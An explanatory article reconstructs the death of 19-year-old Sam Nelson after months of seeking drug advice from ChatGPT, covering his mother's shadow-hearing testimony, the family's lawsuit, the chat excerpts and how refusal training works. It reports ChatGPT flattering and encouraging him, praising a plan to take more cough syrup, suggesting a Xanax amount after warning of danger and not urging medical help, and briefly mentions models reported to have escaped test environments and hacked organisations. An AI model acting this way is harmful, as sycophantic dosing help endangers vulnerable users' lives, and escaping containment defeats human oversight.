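# Leila Turner-Scott's call for AI safety legislation after the death of her son Sam Nelson

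## Who was Sam Nelson, and how did he die?

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025, after about eighteen months of asking ChatGPT for advice about drugs. In September 2026 his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, told a shadow hearing in the US House of Representatives that the chatbot had at first refused to answer his questions but later gave him dosage information. She urged Congress to legislate. His family blames OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, for his death. OpenAI calls the case heartbreaking and says the version he used is no longer available.

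A shadow hearing is a session that members of Congress, usually from the minority party, hold outside the official committee process and without its powers. According to CINA Radio's *ChatGPT, A Deadly Drug Mix, The Death Of A Teen* (2026), Turner-Scott asked them who is responsible when a chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice.

Much of what the public knows about Nelson comes from the complaint that his parents filed in a San Francisco court on 12 May 2026. A complaint opens a lawsuit and sets out the plaintiffs' allegations, which they have yet to prove. This one also includes screenshots of Nelson's chatbot conversations. Although the family's lawyers chose the screenshots, they are better evidence of what the chatbot replied than the family's claims are of why it replied that way.

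### His life and family

Nelson majored in psychology and minored in writing. He had a cat named Simba, and his mother described him as empathetic, funny and close to his family, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site whose report closely follows the 57-page complaint. Turner-Scott and her husband, Angus Scott, are a Texas couple. Scott is Nelson's stepfather, as the couple's interview in CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* shows, though press reports usually call both of them his parents.

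Reports disagree about how far Nelson was through his degree. The complaint says he had recently finished his freshman (first) year. CBS News agrees, calling him a "rising" sophomore, meaning a student between the first and second years. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Medical Advice That Allegedly Killed College Student* calls him a sophomore, and Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) says he started college in 2023, which would put him near the end of his second year when he died. The complaint and the family's own interview are stronger evidence, and they imply that he entered the university in autumn 2024.

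Nelson was still in high school when he began using ChatGPT in spring 2023. At first he used it for ordinary things such as computer problems, homework and celebrity gossip, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). His parents knew and did not worry, because they thought it was a kind of advanced search engine. Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026), citing the complaint, reports that when his mother once questioned whether ChatGPT was always reliable, he answered that it "had to be right" because it had access to everything on the internet. Graphs in the complaint show that his use grew from a few dozen messages a month in early 2023 to about 1,400 a month, or some 47 a day, in the period before his death.

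It is less certain when he first asked about drugs. His family says January 2024. Virdi, in *When ChatGPT Gives Drug Advice*, says late 2023 and cites a chat log dated 19 November, and Gizmodo also reports that he asked about kratom that autumn. A dated log is better evidence than a summary, and November 2023 fits the eighteen months that most accounts give. A Fox News report on the website of radio station WHMI dates a chat about cannabis and Xanax to February 2023, before the earliest screenshot in the complaint, but it then describes May 2025 as "months later", so the year is probably a mistake.

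### The last two days

According to the Fox text, Nelson told his mother in May 2025 that he had become addicted to drugs and alcohol. She took him to a clinic, where staff set out a treatment plan. He died the next day in his bedroom in San Jose.

According to the Fox text, he also told her that his exchanges with the chatbot had led to the addiction. That is hard to reconcile with Turner-Scott's statement to CBS News that she knew about the homework but not the guidance on drugs, though she may have meant the time before that conversation. She told SFGate, the San Francisco news site that first reported the death, that she had "no idea it was even possible to go to this level".

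In the early hours of 31 May, by Harrison Dupré's account of the complaint, Nelson had been drinking and had taken kratom. He told ChatGPT that he felt sick and asked whether Xanax would help. The family alleges that the chatbot recommended it and never urged him to get medical attention. His mother found him unresponsive in bed that afternoon, his lips blue. (Harrison Dupré has her finding him "the next day", apparently counting from the night before.)

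### Cause of death

In Tech Justice Law's press release, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, the family's lawyers attribute Nelson's death to an accidental overdose from a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom. In the complaint, they add that the combination likely depressed his central nervous system until he asphyxiated. They list the substances there without a similar qualification. OpenAI's statements to the press in May 2026 did not address the cause of death.

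The finding attributes Nelson's death to the three substances combined. If Harrison Dupré has the order of events right, he had already taken the other two when he asked about Xanax, so the advice at the centre of the dispute was about adding Xanax to them. The lawyers also allege that ChatGPT suggested Benadryl, an allergy medicine that causes drowsiness, but they don't name it as a cause of death.

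Kratom comes from the leaves of a Southeast Asian tree, and people take it in drinks, pills and powders. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death* describes it as a supplement that sellers market as an energy booster, while Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) describes it as a herbal product with opioid-like effects. Both descriptions are fair, since kratom's main active compounds act on the same brain receptors as morphine and its effects can range from stimulation to heavy sedation.

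Xanax is a brand name for alprazolam, a prescription drug for anxiety and panic. It is a benzodiazepine, a type of drug that strengthens the effect of GABA, a chemical that makes brain cells less active. Alcohol works partly on the same system. Doctors class benzodiazepines and alcohol as depressants, meaning that they slow brain activity, and kratom can act as one too.

These substances slow the brain activity that controls breathing. Cells in the brainstem keep a person breathing automatically and speed up the breathing when carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. Opioid-like drugs slow breathing and weaken the response to carbon dioxide. Benzodiazepines and alcohol deepen sleep, relax the muscles that hold the throat open, and make a person who is short of air less likely to wake up. Each substance therefore weakens a defence that might have compensated for the effects of another. Breathing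 becomes slow and shallow, oxygen levels fall, the person becomes more deeply unconscious, and breathing can stop. This can happen at doses the same person has survived when taking each drug alone, and tolerance to one drug does not reliably protect against the mixture.

It can look like sleep to an observer. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT encouraged Nelson to go to a dark, quiet room, where nobody was likely to notice the difference. The danger of such mixtures was already known in 2025. Since 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration has required benzodiazepines and opioid medicines to carry its most prominent type of warning about taking the two together. Kratom has no such label because it is not an approved medicine.

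### ChatGPT, GPT-4o and refusals

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. OpenAI released it to the public in November 2022. Three years later it had nearly 800 million users a week, according to a memo for a hearing of the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations (2025).

The chatbot's replies come from a large language model, a system trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next words. It generates each answer anew, with words selected partly at random, so the same question can produce different replies. Imran Ahmed, who heads the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, argued in a report on PBS that this makes chatbots riskier than search engines on dangerous subjects. He granted that much of the information is the same, but said the chatbot turns it into a plan for one person, who may see the chatbot as a trusted companion.

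OpenAI sometimes replaces the model behind ChatGPT, and it also adjusts models without renaming them, so someone who opens the app twice, a year apart, may be using quite different systems. In their lawsuit, the family blames GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024 and has since withdrawn from ChatGPT. Harrison Dupré calls it an especially sycophantic version. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or safety.

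Developers get chatbots to refuse certain requests mostly through training, and may add separate filters that check users' messages and the chatbot's replies. The chatbot refused to answer Nelson's early questions about drugs. One screenshot in the complaint shows a refusal on 9 April 2024, about five weeks before GPT-4o launched. The family argues that the new model ended these refusals.

The order of events fits that argument, but too few dates have been published to show exactly when the refusals stopped. After the April refusal, the next answer about taking drugs that PPC Land dates is from 1 December 2024, more than six months after the launch. The full logs would narrow down the timing.

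### The first investigation

SFGate had much of that record before the family sued. In January 2026 it published an investigation by Lester Black and Stephen Council, based on eighteen months of Nelson's chats. According to Longreads' summary, they found that he had used ChatGPT to work out how to take drugs, recover and prepare for the next binge. The early replies were refusals and warnings, but later ones contained the advice he wanted.

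OpenAI said at the time that its rules did not allow ChatGPT to offer detailed guidance on illicit drug use. The company declined to comment on the investigation, Futurism reported, but offered its condolences to the family. So by January 2026 there was good evidence, independent of any lawsuit, that ChatGPT had given Nelson answers that OpenAI did not allow.

The chat logs record what Nelson typed and the replies he received, but readers have to infer whether he followed a given piece of advice and whether he would have taken the same drugs without it. SFGate also quoted Rob Eleveld, cofounder of the AI watchdog group Transparency Coalition, who saw "zero chance" that general-purpose models could ever be safe on this subject, because they have absorbed everything on the internet, including a great deal that is false. That is a campaigner's forecast about all such models, and one student's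 chats are not enough to test it.

### Timeline

PPC Land's account of the complaint supplies most of the dates up to the lawsuit.

- **Spring 2023:** Nelson, still at high school, starts to use ChatGPT; the earliest screenshot in the complaint dates from 25 April.
- **Late 2023:** He first asks about drugs and gets refusals and warnings, according to Virdi.
- **January 2024:** His questions about combining substances begin, by the complaint's dating.
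- **9 April 2024:** A screenshot shows ChatGPT refusing to answer a question about recreational drugs.
- **13 May 2024:** OpenAI launches GPT-4o.
- **3 June 2024:** ChatGPT's memory, which keeps details about a user from one chat to the next, logs his drug problem.
- **1 December 2024:** A screenshot shows ChatGPT setting out pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another.
- **May 2025:** He tells his mother about his addiction, and she takes him to a clinic.
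- **31 May 2025:** He dies at home in San Jose, aged 19.
- **January 2026:** SFGate publishes its investigation; OpenAI announces ChatGPT Health, a service for personal health questions.
- **12 May 2026:** Turner-Scott and Scott sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco County Superior Court.
- **September 2026:** Turner-Scott testifies at the shadow hearing.
- **December 2026:** The family's allegations remain unproved in court.

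## What did Turner-Scott tell the shadow hearing?

Turner-Scott told the hearing that her son had trusted ChatGPT like a friend and that it had assured him the combination he took was safe. She said it had refused him at first but later gave him dosage information. She asked who is responsible for such advice and called for legislation.

The published accounts of her testimony are brief and second-hand. On 18 September 2026 CINA Radio carried a two-sentence summary from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, which covered the trust, the reassurance and the question about responsibility. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian newspaper published in Malayalam, reported the reassurance the same day. Her exact words and the order of her points are therefore uncertain. Most of her points concern conversations she did not witness, for which the chat logs are better evidence than any report of the hearing.

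### Her testimony and how she knew

Turner-Scott had heard her son insist that ChatGPT "had to be right". Calling it a friend goes further than believing its answers, because someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend may also confide in it. SFGate likewise described him as growing closer and closer to it.

Turner-Scott knows about the refusals from Nelson's chat logs. The first that SFGate describes was on 19 November 2023, when Nelson asked about kratom. ChatGPT declined within four seconds and directed him to a health care professional. Eleven seconds later he replied that he hoped he wouldn't overdose, then closed the tab, so a parent in the same house would have had almost no chance of noticing.

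The early refusals are important to her case because they show that ChatGPT could recognise such questions and decline to answer them, at least on those occasions, so it is reasonable to ask what changed. If ChatGPT had answered from the start, OpenAI might have argued that it had not foreseen such questions.

The dosage information also comes from the logs. Turner-Scott gave them to SFGate, so both journalists and the family's lawyers have examined the replies, but they all seem to have worked from the family's copy. OpenAI could confirm or correct that copy from its own records, if it has kept them.

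Turner-Scott's most serious claim, according to Mathrubhumi, was that ChatGPT had assured Nelson "the drug combination" was safe. The short summaries of her testimony are vague about which drugs this meant. Three substances contributed to his death, and assuring him that two were safe together would be different from assuring him about all three. In May, Ars Technica described the mix in the family's allegations as kratom and Xanax, without the alcohol. Turner-Scott may have made the same distinction at the hearing, since it could easily be left out of a one-line summary.

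She did not see that last exchange, but she found her son, and emergency responders could not revive him, according to *ChatGPT's Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen's Overdose* in DoubleBlind, a magazine about psychedelic drugs. The article cites a toxicology report for the cause of death, which is better evidence than the lawyers' summary of that report and does not depend on the logs.

Turner-Scott closed by asking who is responsible. She and her husband have already said in their lawsuit that OpenAI and Altman are. But a trial court's judgment would bind only the parties to the case, and it would rest on laws that predate chatbots capable of conversations like these. Congress could set a rule for every company and every user, which is presumably why she put the question to its members as well as to a judge.

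### Who held the hearing?

The session took place on or before 18 September 2026, the date of the first reports. It is unclear which members convened it, what title they gave it or who else testified. Democrats almost certainly convened it, because Republicans held the House majority and could have called an ordinary hearing.

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-wing members, is an obvious candidate for the hearing's organizer. He had spent August asking for hearings on AI. But his office's *Press Releases* page lists no shadow hearing between 10 August and 15 October, although it lists his letters and bills on AI from the same weeks. He may have taken part in an event someone else organized, or he may not have been involved.

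A shadow hearing differs from an official one in what the members can do before and after the session. To a witness, the session itself can look much the same, with members sitting in a row, witnesses reading statements, and members asking questions. In 2005, for example, John Conyers, then the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, held a shadow hearing about the Iraq war in a basement room of the Capitol.

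| | Committee hearing | Shadow hearing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Who calls it** | The chair, who belongs to the majority party | Any group of members |
| **Subpoenas** | The committee can compel people to attend and hand over documents | None; everyone who attends is a volunteer |
| **Oath** | The committee can swear witnesses in, and lying under oath is a crime | Any oath is a gesture without that legal force |
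| **Record** | An official transcript, which the government usually prints | Whatever the members choose to publish |
| **Bills** | The committee can later amend a bill and send it to the full House | The session cannot move a bill forward |

These differences matter little for Turner-Scott's own evidence, since she came willingly and an oath would not have changed whether the logs were authentic. They matter much more for evidence from OpenAI. The members could not make Altman attend, and they could not demand the company's safety tests or its internal messages about the model, which are the records most likely to show why the refusals stopped.

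The lack of an official record also helps explain why basic facts about the event are hard to establish. Anyone can look up an official hearing years later, usually with the witnesses' written statements, but for a shadow hearing the public depends on the organisers to post a video or transcript.

### Why didn't House Democrats hold an official hearing?

The members who held the shadow hearing could not call an official one. Members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. House rules let a committee's minority call its own witnesses for at least one day, but only after the majority has scheduled a hearing on the subject.

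So on 10 August 2026 the Democrats wrote to the Speaker of the House, the Republican Mike Johnson. Casar and 18 other members urged him to schedule open hearings immediately with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. Casar led the letter with Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee for cybersecurity. The members wanted the executives to answer questions under oath and independent experts to explain the dangers to the public, according to the release from Casar's office, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). They wrote that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI development.

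The letter was a response to announcements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations, not to chatbot deaths. The members wanted to know what had caused these incidents, whether the companies had been negligent, and what regulation would prevent a repeat. They also warned that AI could put millions of Americans out of work.

Johnson had met Altman in June, when Altman was telling Congress to fund AI testing rather than require government approval of models. Johnson called the meeting productive and said he favoured a "light touch" framework. On the day the letter went out, Stanciuc saw no sign that Johnson had changed his mind.

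Casar also wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents, asking for answers by 24 August. Both replied only in part. On 2 September he wrote again, calling their unwillingness to provide the information "deeply concerning", and his office set a new deadline of 15 September. A company that only partly answers a letter from the minority risks bad publicity, but not being held in contempt of Congress, as it would if it ignored a committee's subpoena.

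The first reports of Turner-Scott's testimony appeared three days after that deadline. No public statement connects the August letter to the September shadow hearing, so it is unclear whether Democrats held the hearing because Johnson had turned them down. The letter was about hacking and jobs, while Turner-Scott's testimony was about drug advice, so the hearing may have had a separate origin. The Democrats' lack of power is still the simplest explanation for why they held a shadow hearing instead of an official one.

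### The Senate hearing a year earlier

Other bereaved parents had already testified at an official hearing, held by the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism on 16 September 2025. Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley of Missouri, had called for the hearing after reports of young people dying by suicide following long conversations with chatbots, according to Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots* (2025).

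Matthew Raine testified about his son Adam, who died at 16 after months of talking to ChatGPT. The family has sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot helped Adam explore methods of suicide. Megan Garcia testified about her son Sewell, who died by suicide after using Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. A third parent appeared as Jane Doe to protect her son, who had also used Character.AI and survived. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript US Senate Hearing on Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* also lists two expert witnesses: Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's safety group, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association.

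Garcia told the senators that the companies had "intentionally designed their products to hook our children" and had given chatbots mannerisms that made them seem human, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Turner-Scott similarly described a chatbot that her son trusted like a friend. Her case differs in that Nelson was not trying to die. He said in his first question about kratom that he wanted to avoid an overdose, so a system that checked only for signs of suicidal intent could have missed the danger.

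Unlike the members who heard Turner-Scott, the senators could credibly threaten to subpoena companies that stayed away. Hawley said the subcommittee had invited several of them, including Meta, which he was already investigating over reports that its chatbots could have "sensual" conversations with children. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, told Meta's executives to call her office or potentially face a subpoena, according to Insurance Journal.

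Before the Senate session began, OpenAI announced that it was developing a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and technology to estimate or check users' ages and keep those under 18 off the adult version. The timing suggests that the lawsuits and the prospect of a hearing had some influence on the company. Neither measure would have applied to Nelson at 19, though he had started using ChatGPT in high school.

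### What followed from each hearing

The Government Publishing Office numbered and printed the Senate hearing as a permanent public document, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*. Six weeks after the hearing, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors. On 18 November 2025, a House subcommittee held an official hearing, where members asked experts about the safety risks of chatbots and what Congress or regulators should do. In *US House subcommittee seeks answers to mental health issues*, LaCasse attributes the House hearing to months of headlines about users in crisis, so the Senate hearing was probably only one of several causes.

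The effects of the shadow hearing are harder to identify. On 23 September 2026, within days of the first reports, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal testing is in place. They did not publicly link the bill to Turner-Scott's testimony, and it addresses a different danger. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who signed the August letter, had backed a bill on chatbots in July, before Turner-Scott spoke.

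No member of either party is known to have responded publicly to her testimony. The closest thing to a Republican response came from Hawley, who called for new AI regulation at another official Senate hearing on 30 September. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he was preparing legislation to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. That put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House. His question of who should pay when an AI system does harm was close to Turner-Scott's, but his proposal was about hacking rather than bad advice.

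Democrats won the House and Senate in the November 2026 elections and will gain subpoena power when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. A Democratic committee chair could then invite Turner-Scott to testify again, this time on the official record, and could seek to compel Altman to testify too. However, the committees will have to divide their time between AI chatbots and other subjects. When Hendrix and Jackson updated their list of planned investigations on 24 November, the newest entry was about the chip maker Nvidia.

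## What did ChatGPT tell Sam Nelson?

ChatGPT refused Nelson's earliest known questions about drugs. By December 2024 it was answering such questions, and by May 2025 it was tailoring its advice to his weight and tolerance. In their last conversation, it warned him that taking Xanax with kratom was dangerous, then suggested a dose of Xanax. No published excerpt shows it telling him that the combination was safe.

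Most of the public record comes from two articles. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) is based on Black and Council's review of logs covering the whole eighteen months. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) describes the screenshots in the complaint, most of them with dates. SFGATE is the better source on the chats because its reporters could check what came before and after each quotation, while PPC Land relied on what the lawyers chose. PPC Land also contains errors, such as giving the amount of kratom that Nelson reported on his last night in milligrams where SFGATE has grams, a thousandfold difference.

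### The refusals

On 19 November 2023, Nelson asked ChatGPT about kratom, explaining that he could find little information online. ChatGPT refused to answer. According to the complaint, in January 2024 he began asking how to combine substances safely, including prescription pills, alcohol and nicotine. He often used phrases such as "will I be ok if", and ChatGPT still declined at that stage. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* describes one early refusal in which ChatGPT added that taking drugs could have serious consequences for his health.

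The last refusal with a published date is in a screenshot from 9 April 2024. It came from an earlier model, since GPT-4o launched in May. *Parents say ChatGPT got their son killed with bad advice* (Roth, 2026) mistakenly dates the launch, and with it the change in ChatGPT's replies, to April.

### When did the replies change?

The change came sometime between 9 April and 1 December 2024. The pros-and-cons answer, dated 1 December, is the first published reply to engage with a question about taking drugs.

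On 3 June 2024, ChatGPT's memory stored a note about Nelson's drug problem. This is probably the note that Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT’s Advice Led to Son’s Overdose Death* quotes as "a major substance abuse and polysubstance abuse problem", meaning that he was misusing several drugs. On 27 June, the memory stored a note about his interest in drug use. Nelson had evidently told the chatbot a good deal by then, which would have been hard if their conversations had stopped at a refusal. But the notes don't show that it had started to give him advice.

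The family says the launch of GPT-4o ended the refusals. The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a slower change, in which ChatGPT engaged more readily over time and was discussing dosages for Nelson's weight by his second year at university. Both accounts could be right if the new model began answering in May 2024 and its answers grew more detailed over the following months.

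ChatGPT kept warning Nelson even after it began giving him advice. On 3 February 2025 he asked whether he could safely combine Xanax with cannabis, and ChatGPT replied within seconds with a long message saying he could not. After a short exchange, it told him what kind of cannabis to choose and the most Xanax to take. (SFGATE's date confirms that Fox News gave the wrong year for this conversation.) ChatGPT had earlier refused to help, but now it warned him and then helped anyway, as it did again on the night he died.

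SFGATE also reports that on 9 December 2024 Nelson asked how much Xanax and alcohol would kill a man with some tolerance to both. The article does not include ChatGPT's reply, so it is unclear whether the chatbot answered. It is also hard to tell why Nelson asked without seeing the rest of the conversation. Turner-Scott believes her son was trying to stay safe, and many of his questions are consistent with that. Black and Council agree that the logs contain many attempts to avoid an overdose, but they write that the logs also show him manipulating OpenAI's rules to get the information he wanted.

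### How did the advice become personal?

By spring 2025 ChatGPT was using information about Nelson in its replies. On 2 May it offered him two plans for lowering his tolerance to kratom. It suggested other substances to ease the withdrawal, including one that the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved and that can cause addiction within days. On 13 May it described, stage by stage, how a Xanax high would feel for someone of his weight and tolerance. SFGATE reported that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, which shaped its replies, was full by the time he died.

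ChatGPT's tone also changed after November 2023, when it had refused him with a curt apology. In a later chat, which SFGATE doesn't date, Nelson jokingly replied "love you" to information about mixing Xanax and alcohol, and ChatGPT told him that it loved him too and that he should stay safe. Chat logs in the complaint show it adding emojis to its replies, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told a 19-Year-Old How to Mix Drugs*. A screenshot from 3 September 2024 shows it promising him, "You're never alone."

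The clearest example of encouragement concerns cough syrup, which some people take in large amounts to hallucinate. PPC Land dates a chat about it to 26 May 2025, five days before Nelson's death. SFGATE describes what is probably the same chat, since the product and the recommended amount match. ChatGPT wrote Nelson a dosing plan based on how intoxicated he wanted to be, and later suggested a playlist. When he said he would probably keep texting because he was stuck in a loop of asking it things, it told him to carry on.

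More than nine hours into that conversation, Nelson said he might take a larger amount next time. ChatGPT called this a smart conclusion and praised his "good harm reduction instincts". Harm reduction means giving people who use drugs information and help to lower the danger, without requiring them to stop. A harm reduction worker might well have talked to Nelson about cough syrup, but would hardly have praised a plan to take more of it for a stronger effect. This is the hardest of the published exchanges to defend as an attempt to keep him safe, because he was not in difficulty and had not said he would go ahead regardless of the answer.

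### Did it ever tell him to get help?

On 17 May 2025, two weeks before Nelson died, a friend typing on his account wrote that Nelson had taken an enormous number of Xanax tablets the night before and had a headache so severe that he couldn't type, according to the log. ChatGPT replied that this was "a life-threatening medical emergency" and urged him to get help. SFGATE calls that first message a textbook example of good advice.

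The conversation went on for another ten hours, and ChatGPT's replies softened. It kept warning Nelson that the amounts were dangerous, but it also advised him on lowering his tolerance so that a single tablet would affect him strongly. It told him that Xanax could help with nausea from kratom, an idea he returned to on his last night.

Hours later Nelson seems to have taken the two together. He asked whether the combination could blur his vision, and said he didn't want to hear about the medical dangers because he didn't want to worry. ChatGPT told him, correctly, that the drugs might be depressing his central nervous system. It also said what he felt was "normal under the influence of that combo" and would probably wear off. It did not tell him that blurred vision might be an early sign of a fatal overdose.

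Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE he would have replied that he could not answer without discussing the dangers and that Nelson was right to worry.

The drugs did wear off that time. So when Nelson asked about kratom and Xanax again two weeks later, he had already survived taking them together, and ChatGPT had told him the effects were normal.

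The complaint also contains at least one warning from ChatGPT. In a screenshot that Engadget describes, the chatbot explained the dangers of taking an allergy medicine, cocaine and alcohol in quick succession.

### The last conversation

On 31 May 2025 Nelson first asked ChatGPT about 7-OH, a drug related to kratom with much stronger effects, and then told it how much kratom he had taken. SFGATE says he may actually have been using 7-OH. If so, the chatbot's advice, already bad for kratom, was also based on the wrong drug.

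ChatGPT told him that he had taken too much and that his tolerance was high. According to the complaint, it had told him earlier in the conversation that mixing sedatives and benzodiazepines for a heavily drowsy high is "how people stop breathing".

At 12:21 a.m., Nelson asked whether a small amount of Xanax could relieve nausea from kratom. The Star puts the exchange at around 3 a.m. The two times may well refer to the same moment, because 12:21 a.m. in California is 3:21 a.m. in New York, and someone may have read the log on a computer set to Eastern time.

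ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous and that Nelson should take Xanax only if he had not had alcohol or another depressant. It then said that Xanax could calm his body and "smooth out" the end of the high. Under the words "Your Best Move Right Now", it listed simple remedies for nausea and an amount of Xanax to take if his symptoms felt intense or he was anxious. The Star quotes "Be careful" from the conversation, followed by an amount "if you're gonna do it anyway". The chatbot finished by offering more help if he still felt sick after an hour, including advice on adding Benadryl.

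According to PPC Land, the family also says that Nelson had blurred vision and hiccups as his condition worsened, and that ChatGPT still did not recommend medical attention. Hiccups can be a sign of shallow breathing. SFGATE mentions blurred vision only in the chat of 17 May, so either he had the symptom twice or PPC Land has merged two conversations. If he did report blurred vision on the last night, he gave ChatGPT a sign that he was already in danger.

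Turner-Scott found the conversation weeks later while looking on his computer for his friends' contact details. Until then she had blamed the drugs. She told the New York Times that as she read the logs, she thought, "This robot is becoming his drug buddy."

### Did ChatGPT know he had been drinking?

The published parts of the last conversation do not show Nelson telling ChatGPT that he had drunk alcohol that night. The Star reports that he had been drinking and that he told the chatbot how much kratom he had taken, but not that he mentioned the alcohol. ChatGPT's condition about alcohol also suggests that it did not have this information or did not use it.

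The toxicology report put Nelson's blood alcohol at about one and a half times California's legal limit for driving. SFGATE therefore concludes that he did not follow ChatGPT's advice. That conclusion is true but limited, and it is probably the most helpful fact for OpenAI in the published record.

But Nelson's history with ChatGPT gave reason to suspect alcohol. He had asked it about combining alcohol with drugs in earlier months, as the ABA Journal also reports from the lawsuit, and its memory recorded that he misused several substances. Before suggesting an amount, ChatGPT could have prompted him to say whether he had been drinking. Instead, the condition appeared in the middle of a long reply, and Nelson, who was 19, nauseous and intoxicated, had to apply it himself. Smolin sees the lack of follow-up questions as part of why chatbots can't give medical advice safely.

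The advice would have been unsound even if Nelson had been sober. Smolin said he would never recommend any dose of another depressant, such as Xanax, to someone using kratom.

### Did it say the combination was safe?

In May 2026, well before the shadow hearing, CBS News reported that, according to the lawsuit, ChatGPT had advised Nelson that it was safe to take kratom with Xanax. CINA Radio's summary of Turner-Scott's testimony in September went further, describing the overdose itself as something "the chatbot said was safe".

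The published excerpts from the last night support neither version. Depending on the report, ChatGPT called the combination dangerous, possibly unsafe or, in Boing Boing's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT advised drug combos that killed a college student* (2026), something that "could be risky". In the passage of the family's complaint that Engadget quotes, the lawyers object that ChatGPT "did not tell Sam that this recommended combination would likely kill him". If they had a message in which it called the combination safe, they would surely have led with that.

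Still, Turner-Scott has a point about the effect of the replies, though it would be more accurate to say that ChatGPT warned Nelson about the combination and then helped him take it. It suggested an amount, described the benefits and called it one of his best moves, all of which implied that he could manage the risk. Two weeks earlier, it had told him that the effects of the same two drugs were normal. Someone in his position could reasonably have concluded that a small amount would be all right.

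Other common summaries of the last conversation also need some correction:

| Summary | What the published excerpts show |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT gave no warning of risk (ABA Journal, reporting the allegation) | Wrong. It called the combination dangerous before it suggested an amount. |
| It gave no warning that the mix could be fatal (the family's lawyers) | Right about kratom with Xanax specifically. But it had said that a similar mixture stops people breathing. |
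| Its recommendation was "unprompted" (the family's lawyers) | Partly right. Nelson brought up Xanax himself, and ChatGPT volunteered the amount. |
| It did not tell him to seek medical attention (the family's lawyers) | Apparently right about that night. It had done so on 17 May. |

The lawyers' statements come from Tech Justice Law's press release, which is less precise than the complaint in places. In it, a lawyer says that ChatGPT recommended the drugs "without offering even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal". That is hard to reconcile with the remark about breathing quoted in the complaint.

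### How much of the record is public?

Journalists have described or quoted only a very small part of Nelson's ChatGPT logs, perhaps a few dozen messages. If his use rose at an even rate to about 1,400 messages a month in his last months, the total would be between 15,000 and 20,000. Turner-Scott had spent more than 40 hours on the logs by January 2026 and was still working through them.

SFGATE's reporters and the family's lawyers chose the excerpts, and both were searching the chats for drug advice. The reporters were working on a news investigation before the family had decided to sue, and they included details that favour OpenAI, such as the emergency warning and the condition about alcohol. The lawyers were supporting a claim for damages. Neither selection shows how often ChatGPT refused Nelson after May 2024, or how often it suggested that he see a doctor. If it refused far more often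 than it helped, the answers it gave would be just as dangerous, but the claim that OpenAI had removed the refusals would be much weaker.

In its statements to these journalists, OpenAI has not disputed the excerpts. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in May 2026 that "these interactions took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT". This implies that the interactions happened, but Pusateri did not confirm every quotation or agree that the excerpts were fairly selected.

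OpenAI may still argue that Nelson's chats have been quoted out of context. In the case over Adam Raine's death, it said in November 2025 that the parents had quoted selectively from their son's chats, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. If it does the same with Nelson's logs, a judge could see the full conversations long before the public does.

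## Why would a chatbot refuse a question and later answer it?

The probability that a chatbot refuses a question depends on the model version, the wording, the conversation so far and anything it has stored about the user. All of these changed during the eighteen months in which Nelson asked ChatGPT about drugs. The switch to GPT-4o is the most likely reason that ChatGPT began to answer him more readily between April and December 2024. The switch doesn't explain why replies also became more permissive within single conversations in 2025, which sycophancy and the build-up of earlier messages fit better. No published test separates these causes in his case.

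### How does a model learn to refuse?

A newly built language model doesn't reliably refuse anything. Its training text includes forums where people discuss drug doses, so it may well follow a question about a dose with an answer.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage of training. The company first shows the model a broad set of ideal replies, written by people or existing models, and adjusts the model to make similar replies more likely. If the ideal reply to a question about recreational drugs is a refusal, the model learns to refuse questions like it.

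The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and a scoring system rates them. OpenAI then adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

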